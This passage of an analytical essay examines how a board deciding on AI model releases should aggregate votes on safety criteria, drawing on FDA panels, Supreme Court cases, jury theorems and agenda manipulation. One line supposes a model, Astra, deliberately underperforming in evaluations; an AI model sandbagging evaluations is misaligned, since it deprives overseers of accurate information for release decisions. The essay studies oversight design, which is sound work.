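| Obesity implant | safe 8–1; effective 4–5 | 6–2, one abstention | 4 of 9 |
| Solithromycin | effective 13–0; only one member thought the liver risk adequately studied | 7–6 | 1 of 13 |

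These results cannot be examples of the doctrinal paradox. If every member applied the all-criteria standard, a majority voting yes overall would guarantee a majority on each criterion. So at least one member of the MitraClip panel, two of the implant panel and six of the solithromycin committee must have voted yes overall without accepting both criteria.

MDedge's *FDA panel votes favorably on implanted nerve-blocking device for obesity* reports that the implant's supporters were swayed by evidence that it worked in some patients and was reasonably safe. After the MitraClip vote, panel member Gregory Dehmer cited "the totality of the data" and the device's value for a selected group of patients. Supporters of solithromycin pointed to antibiotic resistance and the shortage of other treatments. The wording of the questions allowed for these judgments. FDA (2016) asked whether solithromycin's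 liver risk had been "adequately characterized", and then whether the drug's efficacy outweighed its risks, so a member could consistently think the risk was poorly understood and still worth taking.

FDA treated the two later products differently. It approved the implant, citing the panel's recommendation, the study results and a survey of patients' preferences, as The Hospitalist reported. It also required a five-year follow-up study. The overall vote seems to have counted for more than the failed vote on effectiveness. With solithromycin, FDA's decision matched the vote on the criterion the drug had failed. The committee voted 7–6 in the drug's favor in early November 2016, but in December FDA declined to approve it and asked for a safety study of about 9,000 patients, according to BioWorld (2016).

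In both cases, advisers' mixed votes gave FDA useful information. FDA could see that only one member was satisfied with the evidence on liver damage, which it could not have learned from the 7–6 result alone.

None of these three meetings can have produced Anscombe's paradox, even if the overall vote counts as a third question. On the solithromycin committee, for example, the paradox would have required at least seven of the 13 members to be on the losing side at least twice. That takes at least 14 losing votes, and the committee cast only seven.

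The votes on MelaFind, a tool that helps doctors assess suspicious moles, could just about fit the paradox. FDAnews' *Despite FDA Concerns, Panel Backs Mela Sciences' Device* gives the results as 10–6 in favor on safety, 8–6 with two abstentions on effectiveness, and 8–7 with one abstention on benefits and risks. For nine of the 16 members to have each voted no on at least two of the three questions, there had to be at least 18 no votes, and there were 19. But this is hard to believe, because at least two of those nine would have had to find the device neither safe nor effective and still not vote no on benefits and risks.

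A hidden case of the doctrinal pattern is more plausible. Only eight members, exactly half the panel, found MelaFind effective, so at most eight can have passed it on both criteria. If even one of those eight also thought it unsafe, most members withheld a yes on at least one criterion, although the device won every vote. Settling this would require a record of how each member voted on each criterion.

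### The record across many meetings

*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 device panel meetings held between January 2011 and June 2016. A majority favored the device in 43 of them. In the other six, most members had also found that the device lacked reasonable assurance of both safety and effectiveness. So no panel in this sample passed a device on both criteria and then rejected it.

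The study also gives the best available evidence about which standard experts use. Of the 521 final votes, 136 came from members who judged the device safe or effective but not both. The study labels these members "uncertain", although some may have been sure that the device was safe but ineffective. Under the all-criteria standard, all 136 should have voted no.

| Final vote | Members who accepted only one of the two criteria | Members who accepted both or neither |
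|---|---|---|
| In favor | 43 (32%) | 318 (83%) |
| Against | 76 (56%) | 47 (12%) |
| Abstained | 17 (13%) | 20 (5%) |

So more than half behaved as if each criterion were necessary, and almost a third did not. Of the 43 who voted in favor, 29 accepted the device's safety but doubted its effectiveness, and another 13 accepted its effectiveness but doubted its safety. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues describe the final vote as one on approval, but FDA had replaced that question with the one on benefits and risks, which encourages members to trade one criterion against another. A board asked whether a model meets every criterion might be less likely to approve one that falls short on a single criterion.

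Gibbs and Gibbs (2018), in *PMA Advisory Panels*, compared 37 device panels from before FDA's 2010 change with 52 from after it. After the change, the average share of yes votes was 86% on safety, 78% on effectiveness and 75% on benefits and risks. With two criteria, an average pass rate above 75% rules out the doctrinal paradox. Safety and effectiveness together averaged 82%, so the paradox could not have occurred on a typical panel. But panels varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points on each question, so some had much closer votes.

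Across the 52 panels, the vote on a device's safety was only weakly correlated with the vote on its effectiveness (0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The vote on benefits and risks was more closely correlated with the votes on safety (0.55) and effectiveness (0.65), as one would expect if members took both into account. These correlations are between panels' vote totals, so we can't tell from them whether the members who voted yes on one question also voted yes on another.

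Drug committees are a less consistent source because FDA does not always ask them to vote on each criterion. FDA's *Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee (AADPAC) Meeting* (2018) listed efficacy and safety as discussion topics for the opioid oliceridine. The committee then voted 8 to 7 against recommending approval, BioPharma Dive reported. Members may have disagreed about efficacy, safety or the balance between them, and the count alone does not show which.

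FDA usually does what its drug committees recommend, although their votes aren't binding. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the votes. They also found that FDA convened these committees less often over time. For devices, FDA was still using the three separate questions at the Medtronic meeting in 2023.

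### Two cases from the US Supreme Court

A court's decisions are binding, and its judges publish their views on each issue as well as on the result, so readers can count the votes both ways.

*Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) concerned a man convicted of murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter. While in prison for another crime, Oreste Fulminante had confessed to a fellow inmate, a paid FBI informant who offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. The jury heard about the confession, and he was sentenced to death. Arizona's supreme court ordered a new trial, and the state appealed.

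The justices considered three questions in turn. First, had the informant's offer coerced the confession? If so, could using a coerced confession at trial ever be a harmless error, meaning one that made no difference to the verdict? And if it could, was the error harmless in this case? Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and the error was not harmless.

| Justices | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on their own view? |
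|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no view given | no |
| **Majority** | **yes, 5–4** | **yes, 5–4** | **no, 5–3** | **no, 5–4** |

The majorities on the issues required a new trial, but only four of the nine justices thought Fulminante should have one. This is the doctrinal paradox, and it matters for a release board because majorities on each criterion could likewise approve a model that most members would reject.

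In Arizona v. Fulminante, Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the confession was voluntary, so in his view the conviction should have stood. But five colleagues had found it coerced. Although nothing obliged him to, Kennedy accepted their finding to give the Arizona court a clear mandate in a capital case. His vote made the judgment 5–4 for a new trial. If all nine justices had voted for the result they personally thought correct, the conviction would have stood, even though a majority had found the confession coerced and a majority had found that using it did harm.

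Anscombe's paradox did not occur. Only Rehnquist and O'Connor were on the losing side of two of the three issues.

In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), the Court followed the votes on the outcome instead. The US Constitution lets federal courts hear lawsuits between citizens of different states. In 1940 Congress extended this to citizens of the District of Columbia, which is not a state. A company from the District then sued a Virginia company in federal court. The law would be valid if either the District counted as a "State" for this purpose or Congress could extend the courts' jurisdiction through its separate power to govern the District.

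| Justices | Does the District count as a state? | Can Congress rely on its other powers? | Is the law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | no | yes | yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | yes | no | yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| **Majority** | **no, 7–2** | **no, 6–3** | **yes, 5–4** |

The Court upheld the law, although a wide majority of the justices rejected each argument for it. Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination" had produced the result. Anscombe's paradox cannot occur with only two issues, and no justice lost on both.

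*Tidewater* has the same structure as the earlier example of three safety advisers who each trust a different safeguard against the same route to harm. If the Court had counted votes on each argument, it would have struck the law down, but it counted votes on the outcome and upheld the law.

These two cases establish that the conflict can happen in a real decision, among nine experts who have read the same briefs, heard the same arguments and had months to respond to one another's drafts. A release board would probably have much less time. Scholars discuss the two cases because they show the conflict so clearly, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

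### Referendums

Referendum voters decide several questions on one ballot, usually by simple majority, and the results are binding. In *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998), Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker studied how many voters choose the combination of answers that wins. Their main real-world example is California's November 1990 election, which had 28 statewide propositions. None of the roughly 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County voted for the winning side on all 28.

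That is less surprising than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no questions have more than 268 million possible combinations of answers, so most combinations were bound to get no votes. It also does not show that Anscombe's paradox occurred, because a voter who agreed with the result on 27 of the propositions still counts toward Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker's paradox, despite being on the losing side only once.

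One of their invented examples, with 13 voters and three propositions, shows the difference. Suppose the voters are members of a release board and the propositions are its criteria. Nine members each fail a model on one criterion, three for each criterion. Three more each fail it on a different pair, and the last member fails it on all three. Each criterion passes 7 to 6, but all 13 members would reject the model under the all-criteria standard because each fails it on at least one criterion. Only four members fail it on most of the criteria, so Anscombe's paradox does not arise.

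Referendums are the weakest of these comparisons because a county's voters do not meet to discuss the ballot and usually have no overall decision to make after voting on the propositions.

### Which procedure people choose, and what discussion changes

When the two ways of counting give different results, someone has to decide which result stands. Kennedy followed the votes on the issues, while the Court in *Tidewater* followed the votes on the outcome, and experiments suggest that ordinary people have no fixed preference either. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon studied this question in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007). His later paper, *Behavioral Evidence for Framing Effects in the Resolution of the Doctrinal Paradox* (2010), reports that the framing of a case affects how people resolve it. If a developer asked its board members which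 procedure they preferred, their answers might depend on the example it used.

Discussion before a vote can change opinions on a single question. At the Medtronic meeting, Lange asked for a show of opinion on whether every patient should have an ultrasound scan after the procedure. Eight people thought so and six did not. Robert Yeh then argued that scans can lead to a series of further tests and should not be compulsory without evidence that they help, and Damluji agreed. When Lange asked again, ten people opposed the requirement.

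After a full day of discussion, the panel still disagreed on the main question, splitting 7–6 on effectiveness. Lange said members seemed to be picking the data that supported their own conclusions. Bates ended the meeting as conflicted as the day before, when the same panel had considered a rival device, the Paradise system. Paradise won all three of its votes, by 12–0, 8–3 with one abstention, and 10–2, as Vascular News' *FDA panel split on risk and benefit of Symplicity Spyral renal* reported.

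Hiding votes until everyone has voted seems to matter less than people expected. One former panel member told Gibbs and Gibbs that secret ballots would make panels more divided, because members could no longer follow a forceful colleague who had voted first. Instead, the share of yes votes rose from 71% under the old system to 80% across the three new questions. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14), and FDA changed the questions at the same time as the ballot. Gibbs and Gibbs add that the agency may have been sending better applications to its panels by then.

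Maisel-Campbell and colleagues counted almost 659,000 words spoken by panel members and found that those who spoke more were more likely to abstain or vote against the majority. Dissenters may talk more because they are trying to persuade the others. Panels that voted unanimously had a larger share of biostatisticians than divided ones (15.8% versus 11.1%). Biostatisticians may help members agree by explaining the trial data, but a correlation across 49 meetings is weak evidence for that.

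A release board can avoid the conflict even when its members disagree. As the section on likelihood explained, the conflict cannot arise among members who rank the safeguards in the same order and differ only in strictness. Some evidence suggests that discussion moves people toward this kind of orderly disagreement. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings of policy options before and after organized discussions. Afterward, more of the rankings fitted a single line, such as one from left to right, with each person preferring the options closest to their own position. The effect was larger on issues that had received less public attention. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

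The participants were members of the public ranking policies, so the result is weak evidence about experts who vote pass or fail. After discussion, specialists might agree on which safeguard is weakest and differ only on whether it is good enough. They might just as easily still each be worried about their own field.

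## Whether the criterion votes or the overall verdict should decide

If the two results still differ after discussion, a board needs to know which one counts. Under a **criterion-first procedure**, the votes on the criteria determine the decision, as under the gate rule. Under an **overall-vote procedure**, only the members' verdicts on the release count. Voting theorists call these procedures premise-based and conclusion-based, respectively.

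The argument against the gate rule is short:

1. Most members of the board would reject the model.
2. If most members of a competent board would reject a model, releasing it is a mistake.
3. The board released it because every criterion passed.
4. So the release was a mistake.

Premise 3 is a matter of record. Premise 1 can be doubtful, because members may change their minds when they see how their colleagues voted. For example, Justice Kennedy voted for a new trial in *Fulminante* once five colleagues had found the confession coerced. But most members may still want to reject the model after everyone has seen all the votes.

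Premise 2 could mean that a model most members would reject is probably unsafe. But a majority can be wrong about that, and in the two-criteria table the two objectors disagree about why the model is unsafe. One thinks the biological safeguards suffice and the cyber safeguards don't, and the other thinks the reverse. Each objector's reason lost 2–1, with the other objector voting against it. One could similarly argue that refusing release would be a mistake, because most members find each safeguard adequate and the policy is to release models with adequate safeguards. Both arguments appeal to a majority, so we need some other reason to prefer one majority to the other.

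Premise 2 could also mean that a board has no right to overrule its members, whatever the facts about the model. Whether it has that right depends on the job the developer gave the board.

### Reasons to let the criterion votes decide

Pettit discusses groups that an outside authority has told to decide only on certain considerations, such as promotions committees and public boards with a specific brief. A release board with a written list of criteria is one such group. Pettit thinks these groups should stand by their findings so that others can challenge their decisions. He compares a group that ignores its findings to someone who agrees that a car is desirable and that a Volvo is the best one to buy, and then decides against buying a Volvo.

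Suppose a board refuses a model by overall vote, and the engineers ask what to fix. The board cannot name a safeguard, because each one has a majority of members who think it is adequate.

Each member could publish their own reasons, as judges do. Pettit doubts that this is enough, since a group outlasts its members and may have too many to question individually. That worry seems weak for a board of five. Engineers who read that one member objects to the biological safeguards and another to the cyber safeguards can work on both. They would learn more from the two opinions than from a list of passes.

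Pettit also points out that a group's past judgments limit what it can consistently decide later. If a board accepts a biological filter in March and refuses a model with the same filter in June, though no majority finds anything else wrong with the model, developers can't tell what standard they have to meet. But if the March finding was a mistake, relying on it in June to stay consistent repeats the mistake.

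In Pettit's view, a group may also restore consistency by keeping its decision and revising a finding. So a board that still wants to refuse a model after passing it on every criterion could reopen the weakest criterion and fail the model on it.

Separate votes can also make better use of expertise. List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, considers a version in which members vote only on the criterion they specialize in. They may judge it better than their colleagues would, but fewer people are voting on it to correct one another's errors. In a group of 51 people who are each right 60% of the time, dividing three questions among three teams of 17 improves accuracy if specializing raises that figure above about 67%. Small boards need a larger improvement. If three members are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, so a specialist who decides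 alone has to be right more often than that. When everyone votes on everything, the board loses this advantage, because four generalists can outvote the one person who knows the field.

### Reasons to let the overall vote decide

In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List (2006) describes a "minimal liberal" view on which a group needs to agree on what to do but not on why. In one of his examples, every member of a legislature wants to protect a natural habitat, some for scientific reasons, some for religious reasons and some for economic reasons. Each reason fails when put to a vote. If the legislature followed those votes, it would leave the habitat unprotected, even though every member wants to protect it.

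Refusing a model is like saving a habitat in that one reason is enough, such as a single inadequate safeguard. People can keep their religious reasons for saving a habitat private without much loss, but a developer needs to know which safeguard worried the board. The board therefore has good reason to record its members' objections, but the developer's need for that information is a poor reason to approve a model most members would reject.

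Members are also accountable for the release. If the model helps someone carry out an attack, a member who thought it unsafe will find little comfort in having answered three narrower questions honestly. Officials often apply rules whose results they dislike, and a member who accepted the procedure could be said to have accepted this too. That argument is reasonable when the worst outcome is an undeserved promotion, but less convincing when many people could die.

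An overall vote also lets members act on dangers that no criterion covers, such as the combined risk from several small ones or an interaction between two features. But Bovens and Rabinowicz note in *Democracy and Argument* that voters who give only a final verdict may ignore one of the prescribed criteria or add private concerns. On a release board, a member could vote yes because a competitor is about to launch, and no one could tell from the tally. The developer could instead keep the criterion votes and add a criterion on combined risk, which would cover the dangers it can foresee.

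### Condorcet's jury theorem

These arguments don't settle which procedure is more often right about the model. The usual starting point is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question of fact, each has the same probability above one half of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time in a group of five and 98.8% of the time in a group of 11.

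According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's theorem was the first and simplest of many such results, which differ in the kind of question, the voting procedure and the assumptions about the voters. Condorcet's version requires voters to be right more than half the time on the question put to them. As the section on likelihood explained, people can be right that often on each criterion but not on the overall verdict. A large committee of such people voting on the overall verdict would reject nearly every model, good or bad. List compares such a vote to a medical test that gives the same result for every patient.

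Bovens and Rabinowicz used the theorem to compare the two procedures. In their example, a university department decides whether a candidate deserves tenure, which requires being good enough at both teaching and research. Every voter is equally reliable on both questions, and all errors are independent. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask how often each procedure reaches the right decision, and how often it does so for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake about teaching or research.

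Voting criterion by criterion is always better at reaching the right decision for the right reasons. If most voters are right about both questions, a majority is right about each, but a majority can also be right about each question when most voters are wrong about at least one. When only the decision matters, voting criterion by criterion is still better in most cases. An overall vote can do better when the committee is small, its members are not very reliable and few candidates deserve tenure.

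The overall vote has this advantage because voters can reach the right verdict despite misjudging the criteria. Suppose the candidate is a poor teacher and an excellent researcher. A voter who gets both facts backward will still vote against tenure, which is the right verdict. This can happen only when the candidate does not deserve tenure, so the effect matters most when many candidates are undeserving.

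List thinks counting correct decisions can be misleading when good candidates are rare. If only 2% of models were safe enough to release, a board that refused every model without reading the evidence would be right 98% of the time. He therefore looks separately at how a procedure treats good candidates and bad ones. For a release board, that means comparing **false approvals**, where the board releases a model that actually fails a criterion, with **false rejections**, where it refuses one that actually passes them all.

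### Error rates for a board of five

Suppose a board has five members and three criteria, all necessary for approval. Each member judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. In an overall vote, members reject the model if they think it fails any criterion.

First, take a model that fails exactly one criterion in fact.

- **Criterion-first.** The majority is wrong about a given criterion 5.8% of the time. To approve this model, the board must be wrong about the criterion that fails and right about the other two. The chance is 0.058 × 0.942 × 0.942, or about **5.1%**.
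- **Overall vote.** A member votes for release after being wrong about the failing criterion and right about the other two, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%. At least three of the five members must do this for the board to approve the model, and the chance of that is about **1.7%**.

Now take a model that passes all three.

- **Criterion-first.** The board has to be right about every criterion. The chance is 0.942³, or 83.6%, so it falsely rejects the model about **16.4%** of the time.
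- **Overall vote.** A member passes the model on everything with a chance of 0.8³, or 51.2%. The chance that at least three members do so is 52.2%, so the board falsely rejects the model about **47.8%** of the time.

The overall vote produces a third as many false approvals as the criterion votes, but almost three times as many false rejections. It approves a good model only slightly more than half the time.

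To find the break-even point, let *f* be the share of models that fail one criterion, and assume the rest pass them all. Let *A* be the cost of a false approval and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Choosing the criterion-first procedure adds 3.4 percentage points of false approvals, at an expected cost of 0.0343 × *f* × *A*. Choosing the overall vote adds 31.4 points of false rejections, at an expected cost of 0.3136 × (1 − *f*) × *R*. The overall vote is therefore better when

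(*f* × *A*) / ((1 − *f*) × *R*) > 0.3136 / 0.0343 ≈ 9.2.

The harm of a false approval, multiplied by the share of models that are bad, has to be more than about nine times the harm of a false rejection multiplied by the share that are good. If half the models are bad, a false approval must be at least 9.2 times as harmful as a false rejection. If one in ten is bad, it must be about 82 times as harmful, and if one in a hundred is bad, about 900 times.

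If all three criteria are necessary, the two procedures disagree only when the criterion votes approve a model and the overall vote rejects it. This happens to 31.4% of good models and 3.4% of bad ones. If half of all models are bad, about 90% of the models the procedures disagree on are good. So on these assumptions, premise 2 is false if it means that a model most members would reject is probably unsafe.

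The break-even point rises steeply as members become more reliable.

| Each member is right | False approvals, criterion-first | False approvals, overall vote | False rejections, criterion-first | False rejections, overall vote | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14.8% | 2.4% | 68.2% | 92.9% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% | 4.1 |
| 80% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 16.4% | 47.8% | 9.2 |
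| 90% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12.7% | 27 |

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, found the same pattern for two criteria. They proved that the criterion-first procedure is better whenever false approvals and false rejections count equally, for any odd number of members who are each right more than half the time. For a committee of 11 whose members are right 60% of the time, their figures imply that the overall vote becomes better when false approvals count about 2.6 times as much as false rejections. That ratio rises to about 11 if members are right 75% of the time and about 64 if they are right 90% of the time.

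### Members who forgive a failure

The overall vote is more cautious in these calculations because every member treats every criterion as necessary. Real experts may not. On the FDA panels, almost a third of the members who thought a device met only one of its two criteria still voted for it.

Suppose release board members behave similarly, and vote a third of the time to release a model they fail on exactly one criterion. With 80% reliability, a member would then vote 32% of the time to release a model that fails one criterion, up from 12.8%. The overall vote would falsely approve such a model 19% of the time and falsely reject a good one 25% of the time. The criterion-first procedure makes both errors less often, at rates of 5.1% and 16.4%.

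A release board might be less forgiving than a device panel. But a developer that chooses an overall vote to be cautious should first find out how the board's members would vote on a model with one inadequate safeguard.

### Errors that members share

Members of a release board see the same test results, so one misleading test can fool them all. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. The votes then depend on the truth only through that evidence. Adding members can help correct misreadings of the evidence, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading.

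Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests of the failing criterion are so misleading that all five members pass it. Otherwise, the members make independent errors as before. False approvals rise from 5.1% to 13.5% under the criterion-first procedure, and from 1.7% to 9.0% under the overall vote. The break-even ratio falls a little, to about 7.

The overall vote keeps a small advantage because members wrongly doubt the two safeguards that work. When the tests mislead every member, these doubts still lead the overall vote to block the model about a quarter of the time. In this example, avoiding the misleading test would prevent more false approvals than changing the voting procedure.

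If members share every error, they always vote alike, so both procedures give the same verdict. The board is then no more accurate than one member. It falsely approves 12.8% of models with one failing criterion and falsely rejects 48.8% of good ones.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a basic tension between the theorem's two assumptions, that the votes are independent and that each voter is right more than half the time. The votes can be treated as independent only if whatever influences all the voters, including the evidence, is held fixed. But if that evidence is misleading, the voters are probably not right more than half the time.

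### Members who know different things

The calculations also assume that every vote is equally good evidence. If so, only the number of passes on each criterion matters for judging the model, not which members cast them. That supports Pettit, who thinks a decision should not depend on how much the majorities overlap.

When board members are specialists, it matters who objects. In the earlier table, five specialists each failed the model in their own field, and every criterion passed 4–1. Suppose specialists are right 95% of the time in their own field and 60% of the time elsewhere. A fail from the specialist in that field multiplies the odds that the safeguard is inadequate by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Four passes from colleagues multiply the odds that it is adequate by (0.60/0.40)⁴, or about 5. The specialist's vote therefore outweighs the other four combined. Even if each safeguard had a 90% chance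 of being adequate before the votes, the chance that all five are adequate is about 18% after them.

The board would release this model if it went by the criterion votes, but rejects it 5–0 in the overall vote. The overall vote is right here because each specialist's objection is enough to determine that specialist's verdict. The criterion votes would also block the model if the board weighted them properly for expertise. List cites a result that each vote should count in proportion to log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the voter's chance of being right. That would give a specialist about seven times the weight of a colleague. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that even weights with random errors can make up for almost any pattern of incompetence among voters. But jury theorems are mostly about large groups, and a new release board would have almost no record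 for estimating anyone's reliability.

Members may also be able to tell that something is wrong without knowing what. List gives the example of a space agency's board that has to decide whether a shuttle is safe to fly. If a component is faulty, each expert is more likely than not to notice a danger, but has less than an even chance of identifying the component. As the board grows, the overall vote becomes almost certain to be right, while voting on each component becomes almost certain to clear the shuttle, because the experts suspect different components and no single component gets a majority against it.

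The effect is already large with five members. Suppose that when a model has a serious flaw, each member has a 75% chance of sensing it and blames one of the three criteria, each with equal probability. The criterion-first procedure releases the flawed model 69% of the time, and the overall vote releases it 10% of the time. If each member also has a 25% chance of raising a false alarm about a good model, the criterion-first procedure rejects a good model 1.5% of the time, and the overall vote rejects it 10% of the time. The overall vote is then better unless a false approval counts less than about 15% as much as a false rejection.

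Release boards probably face both kinds of problem. Whether a filter blocks questions about growing pathogens is fairly separate from the other criteria, so members can judge it on its own evidence. Misalignment can be more like the faulty shuttle. A member who suspects a model of deliberately underperforming in evaluations, as Astra could, has a reason to distrust all of its results but may have no particular reason to fail it on biological misuse.

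### When the harm could be catastrophic

A false rejection usually means a few months' delay, because the developer can improve the model or gather better evidence and submit it again. A false approval could let a model help someone cause mass deaths, which nobody can undo. Even counting a false approval as 900 times as bad as a false rejection therefore seems low. The overall vote is then the better procedure, as long as members don't vote to approve a model they think fails a criterion.

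It would still be a poor safeguard. It refuses nearly half of the good models, so developers will want to resubmit them. A model with a failing criterion has about a one in 58 chance of approval in a single review. If the board reviewed the same unchanged model three times with independent errors, the chance of at least one approval would rise to about 5.1%, the same as in a single review under the gate rule.

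The developer also cannot treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad. Any procedure that ever approves a model has some chance of approving a dangerous one, so the developer would have to reject every model. It has to decide how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection, and how much risk it will accept.

With those numbers, the board can see what is wrong with the approval in the five-by-three table. Suppose again that each member is right 80% of the time, and that each safeguard had a 90% chance of being adequate before the vote. A 3–2 vote in a safeguard's favor raises that chance to about 97%. The chance that all three are adequate is then about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that at least one is not. The board should refuse the model if a false approval is more than about 12 times as bad as a false rejection, which it clearly is when the harm could be catastrophic.

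So the approval is a mistake, but not for the reason given in premise 2. If the same six fails had all come from members 1 and 2, the overall vote would also have approved the model, yet the chance of an inadequate safeguard would still be 8%. Neither procedure accounts for the narrow margins. List notes that criminal trials often require more than a simple majority to avoid convicting innocent people, and a board could likewise require more than a simple majority to avoid passing inadequate safeguards.

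## How the drafting of criteria and strategic votes can change the result

The wording of the criteria can change the outcome even if no member's opinion changes. Members can also change the outcome by voting against a safeguard they think is adequate. The comparison of the two procedures excluded both possibilities by assuming a fixed list of criteria and honest votes.

### Merging two criteria

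In the five-by-three table, the gate rule approves a model that three of the five members would reject. Suppose the board replaces the first two criteria with one question, whether the safeguards against biological and cyber misuse are both adequate.

| | Biological and cyber misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | fail | fail |
| Member 2 | fail | fail |
| Member 3 | fail | pass |
| Member 4 | pass | pass |
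| Member 5 | pass | pass |
| **Board** | **fails 3–2** | **passes 3–2** |

Member 1 votes no because of the cyber safeguards, member 2 because of the biological ones and member 3 because of both. The gate rule now blocks the release. There are five ways to group three criteria, and this board approves the model only if it votes on each one separately.

Neither list looks rigged, since OpenAI's documents from November 2026 use both groupings. Its account of managing risk has misuse as one heading, and its system card has separate biological and cyber assessments.

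If members vote honestly, merging criteria can make the gate rule stricter but never more lenient. Anyone who passes the model on a merged criterion also passes it on each part, so a majority on the merged criterion guarantees a majority on each part. Merging all the criteria leaves one question, whether all the safeguards suffice, which is the overall vote under the all-criteria standard. Whoever groups the criteria therefore chooses a procedure between voting on each criterion separately and holding one overall vote.

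With five members who are each right 80% of the time, merging two of the three criteria raises the false rejection rate from 16.4% to 29.4%. A single overall vote raises it to 47.8%. If one safeguard is inadequate, merging lowers the false approval rate from 5.1% to 3.0% when that safeguard is in the merged pair, and to 4.3% when it is voted on separately.

### Splitting one criterion

Splitting a criterion has the opposite effect. Suppose three of five members think a model's safeguards are insufficient, two because of misuse and one because of misalignment.

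| | Do the safeguards suffice? | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | no | fail | pass |
| Member 2 | no | fail | pass |
| Member 3 | no | pass | fail |
| Member 4 | yes | pass | pass |
| Member 5 | yes | pass | pass |
| **Board** | **no, 3–2** | **passes 3–2** | **passes 4–1** |

The board rejects the model if it votes on the single question but approves it if it votes on the two separate questions. If member 1 is worried about biological misuse and member 2 about cyber misuse, the board can split the misuse question too, and all three criteria then pass 4–1. The approval looks more secure than before, although the same three members still object.

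A developer that wanted a release could keep splitting questions until none drew three objections. It might also split a question simply because different teams built the safeguards, and the effect on the vote would be the same.

### Redrafting a question

A drafter can also reverse a finding by replacing a question with others whose answers together settle it. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines the chair of a central bank whose board does not expect prices to rise. Instead of asking whether prices will rise, the chair asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would make prices rise. A majority says yes to each, and the two answers together imply that prices will rise.

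On a release board, the same pattern could come from comparing a model with its predecessor.

| | Do the biological safeguards suffice? | Are they as strong as the last model's? | If they are, do they suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | no | no | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | **no, 2–1** | **yes, 2–1** | **yes, 2–1** |

Member 1 would accept the old level of protection but thinks the new safeguards fall below it. Member 2 thinks the new safeguards match the old ones, but that a more capable model needs better. The board finds the safeguards inadequate if it votes directly on whether they are adequate, but clears them if it votes in two steps.

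The choice of questions can change the result even when the number of questions stays the same. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) gives an example adapted from the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. One of three committee members wants to move both the parliament and the government, one only the parliament and one only the government. If they vote on each move separately, both pass 2–1. If they vote on whether to move the parliament and whether the two should be in the same city, the first question passes 2–1 but the second fails 2–1, so only the parliament moves. In either version, a yes to both questions means moving both the parliament and the government.

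Cariani and colleagues doubt that every decision has one correct set of basic questions. If a group can't agree on a set and nobody has the authority to choose one, it is unclear what its members would be arguing about. A release board is somewhat better off, because it can ask which questions match things that engineers can test and repair separately. This test would rule out replacing the direct question with a comparison to the last model, but it wouldn't settle whether misuse is one criterion or two.

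Dietrich proves that a better voting rule mostly can't make the wording irrelevant. Suppose a group must always give complete and consistent answers, and changing the questions must never reverse a finding, including findings that follow from its answers but aren't on the list of questions. If there is more than one question, either one member decides everything or the result is the same however people vote.

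Dietrich also considers a weaker demand, but it helps little. The rule must protect the findings on the list, plus any implied finding that every member supports, and must adopt the members' answers whenever they all agree on everything. With as few as three independent criteria, any such rule is a dictatorship. If three members each object to a different safeguard, they all agree that at least one is inadequate, but the majority votes on each safeguard imply that none is.

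These results don't apply to an overall vote, because it doesn't decide the individual criteria. Its result could still depend on which criteria are listed if members decide how to vote by counting the criteria a model fails, as when adding criteria for privacy and medical advice turned three objectors into supporters.

### Voting no on a safeguard that works

Suppose that, under the original three criteria, member 1 wants to stop the release. Member 1 thinks the cyber and misalignment safeguards are inadequate but has already been outvoted on both. The biological safeguards, which member 1 thinks are adequate, pass 3–2 with member 1's support. If member 1 votes no on them instead, they fail 3–2 and the gate rule blocks the model.

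Members 2 and 3 could each do the same with the one criterion they think the model meets, so one false vote from any of the three is enough to block the model. Under the count rule, blocking it would take two false votes, because the model can fail one criterion and still pass.

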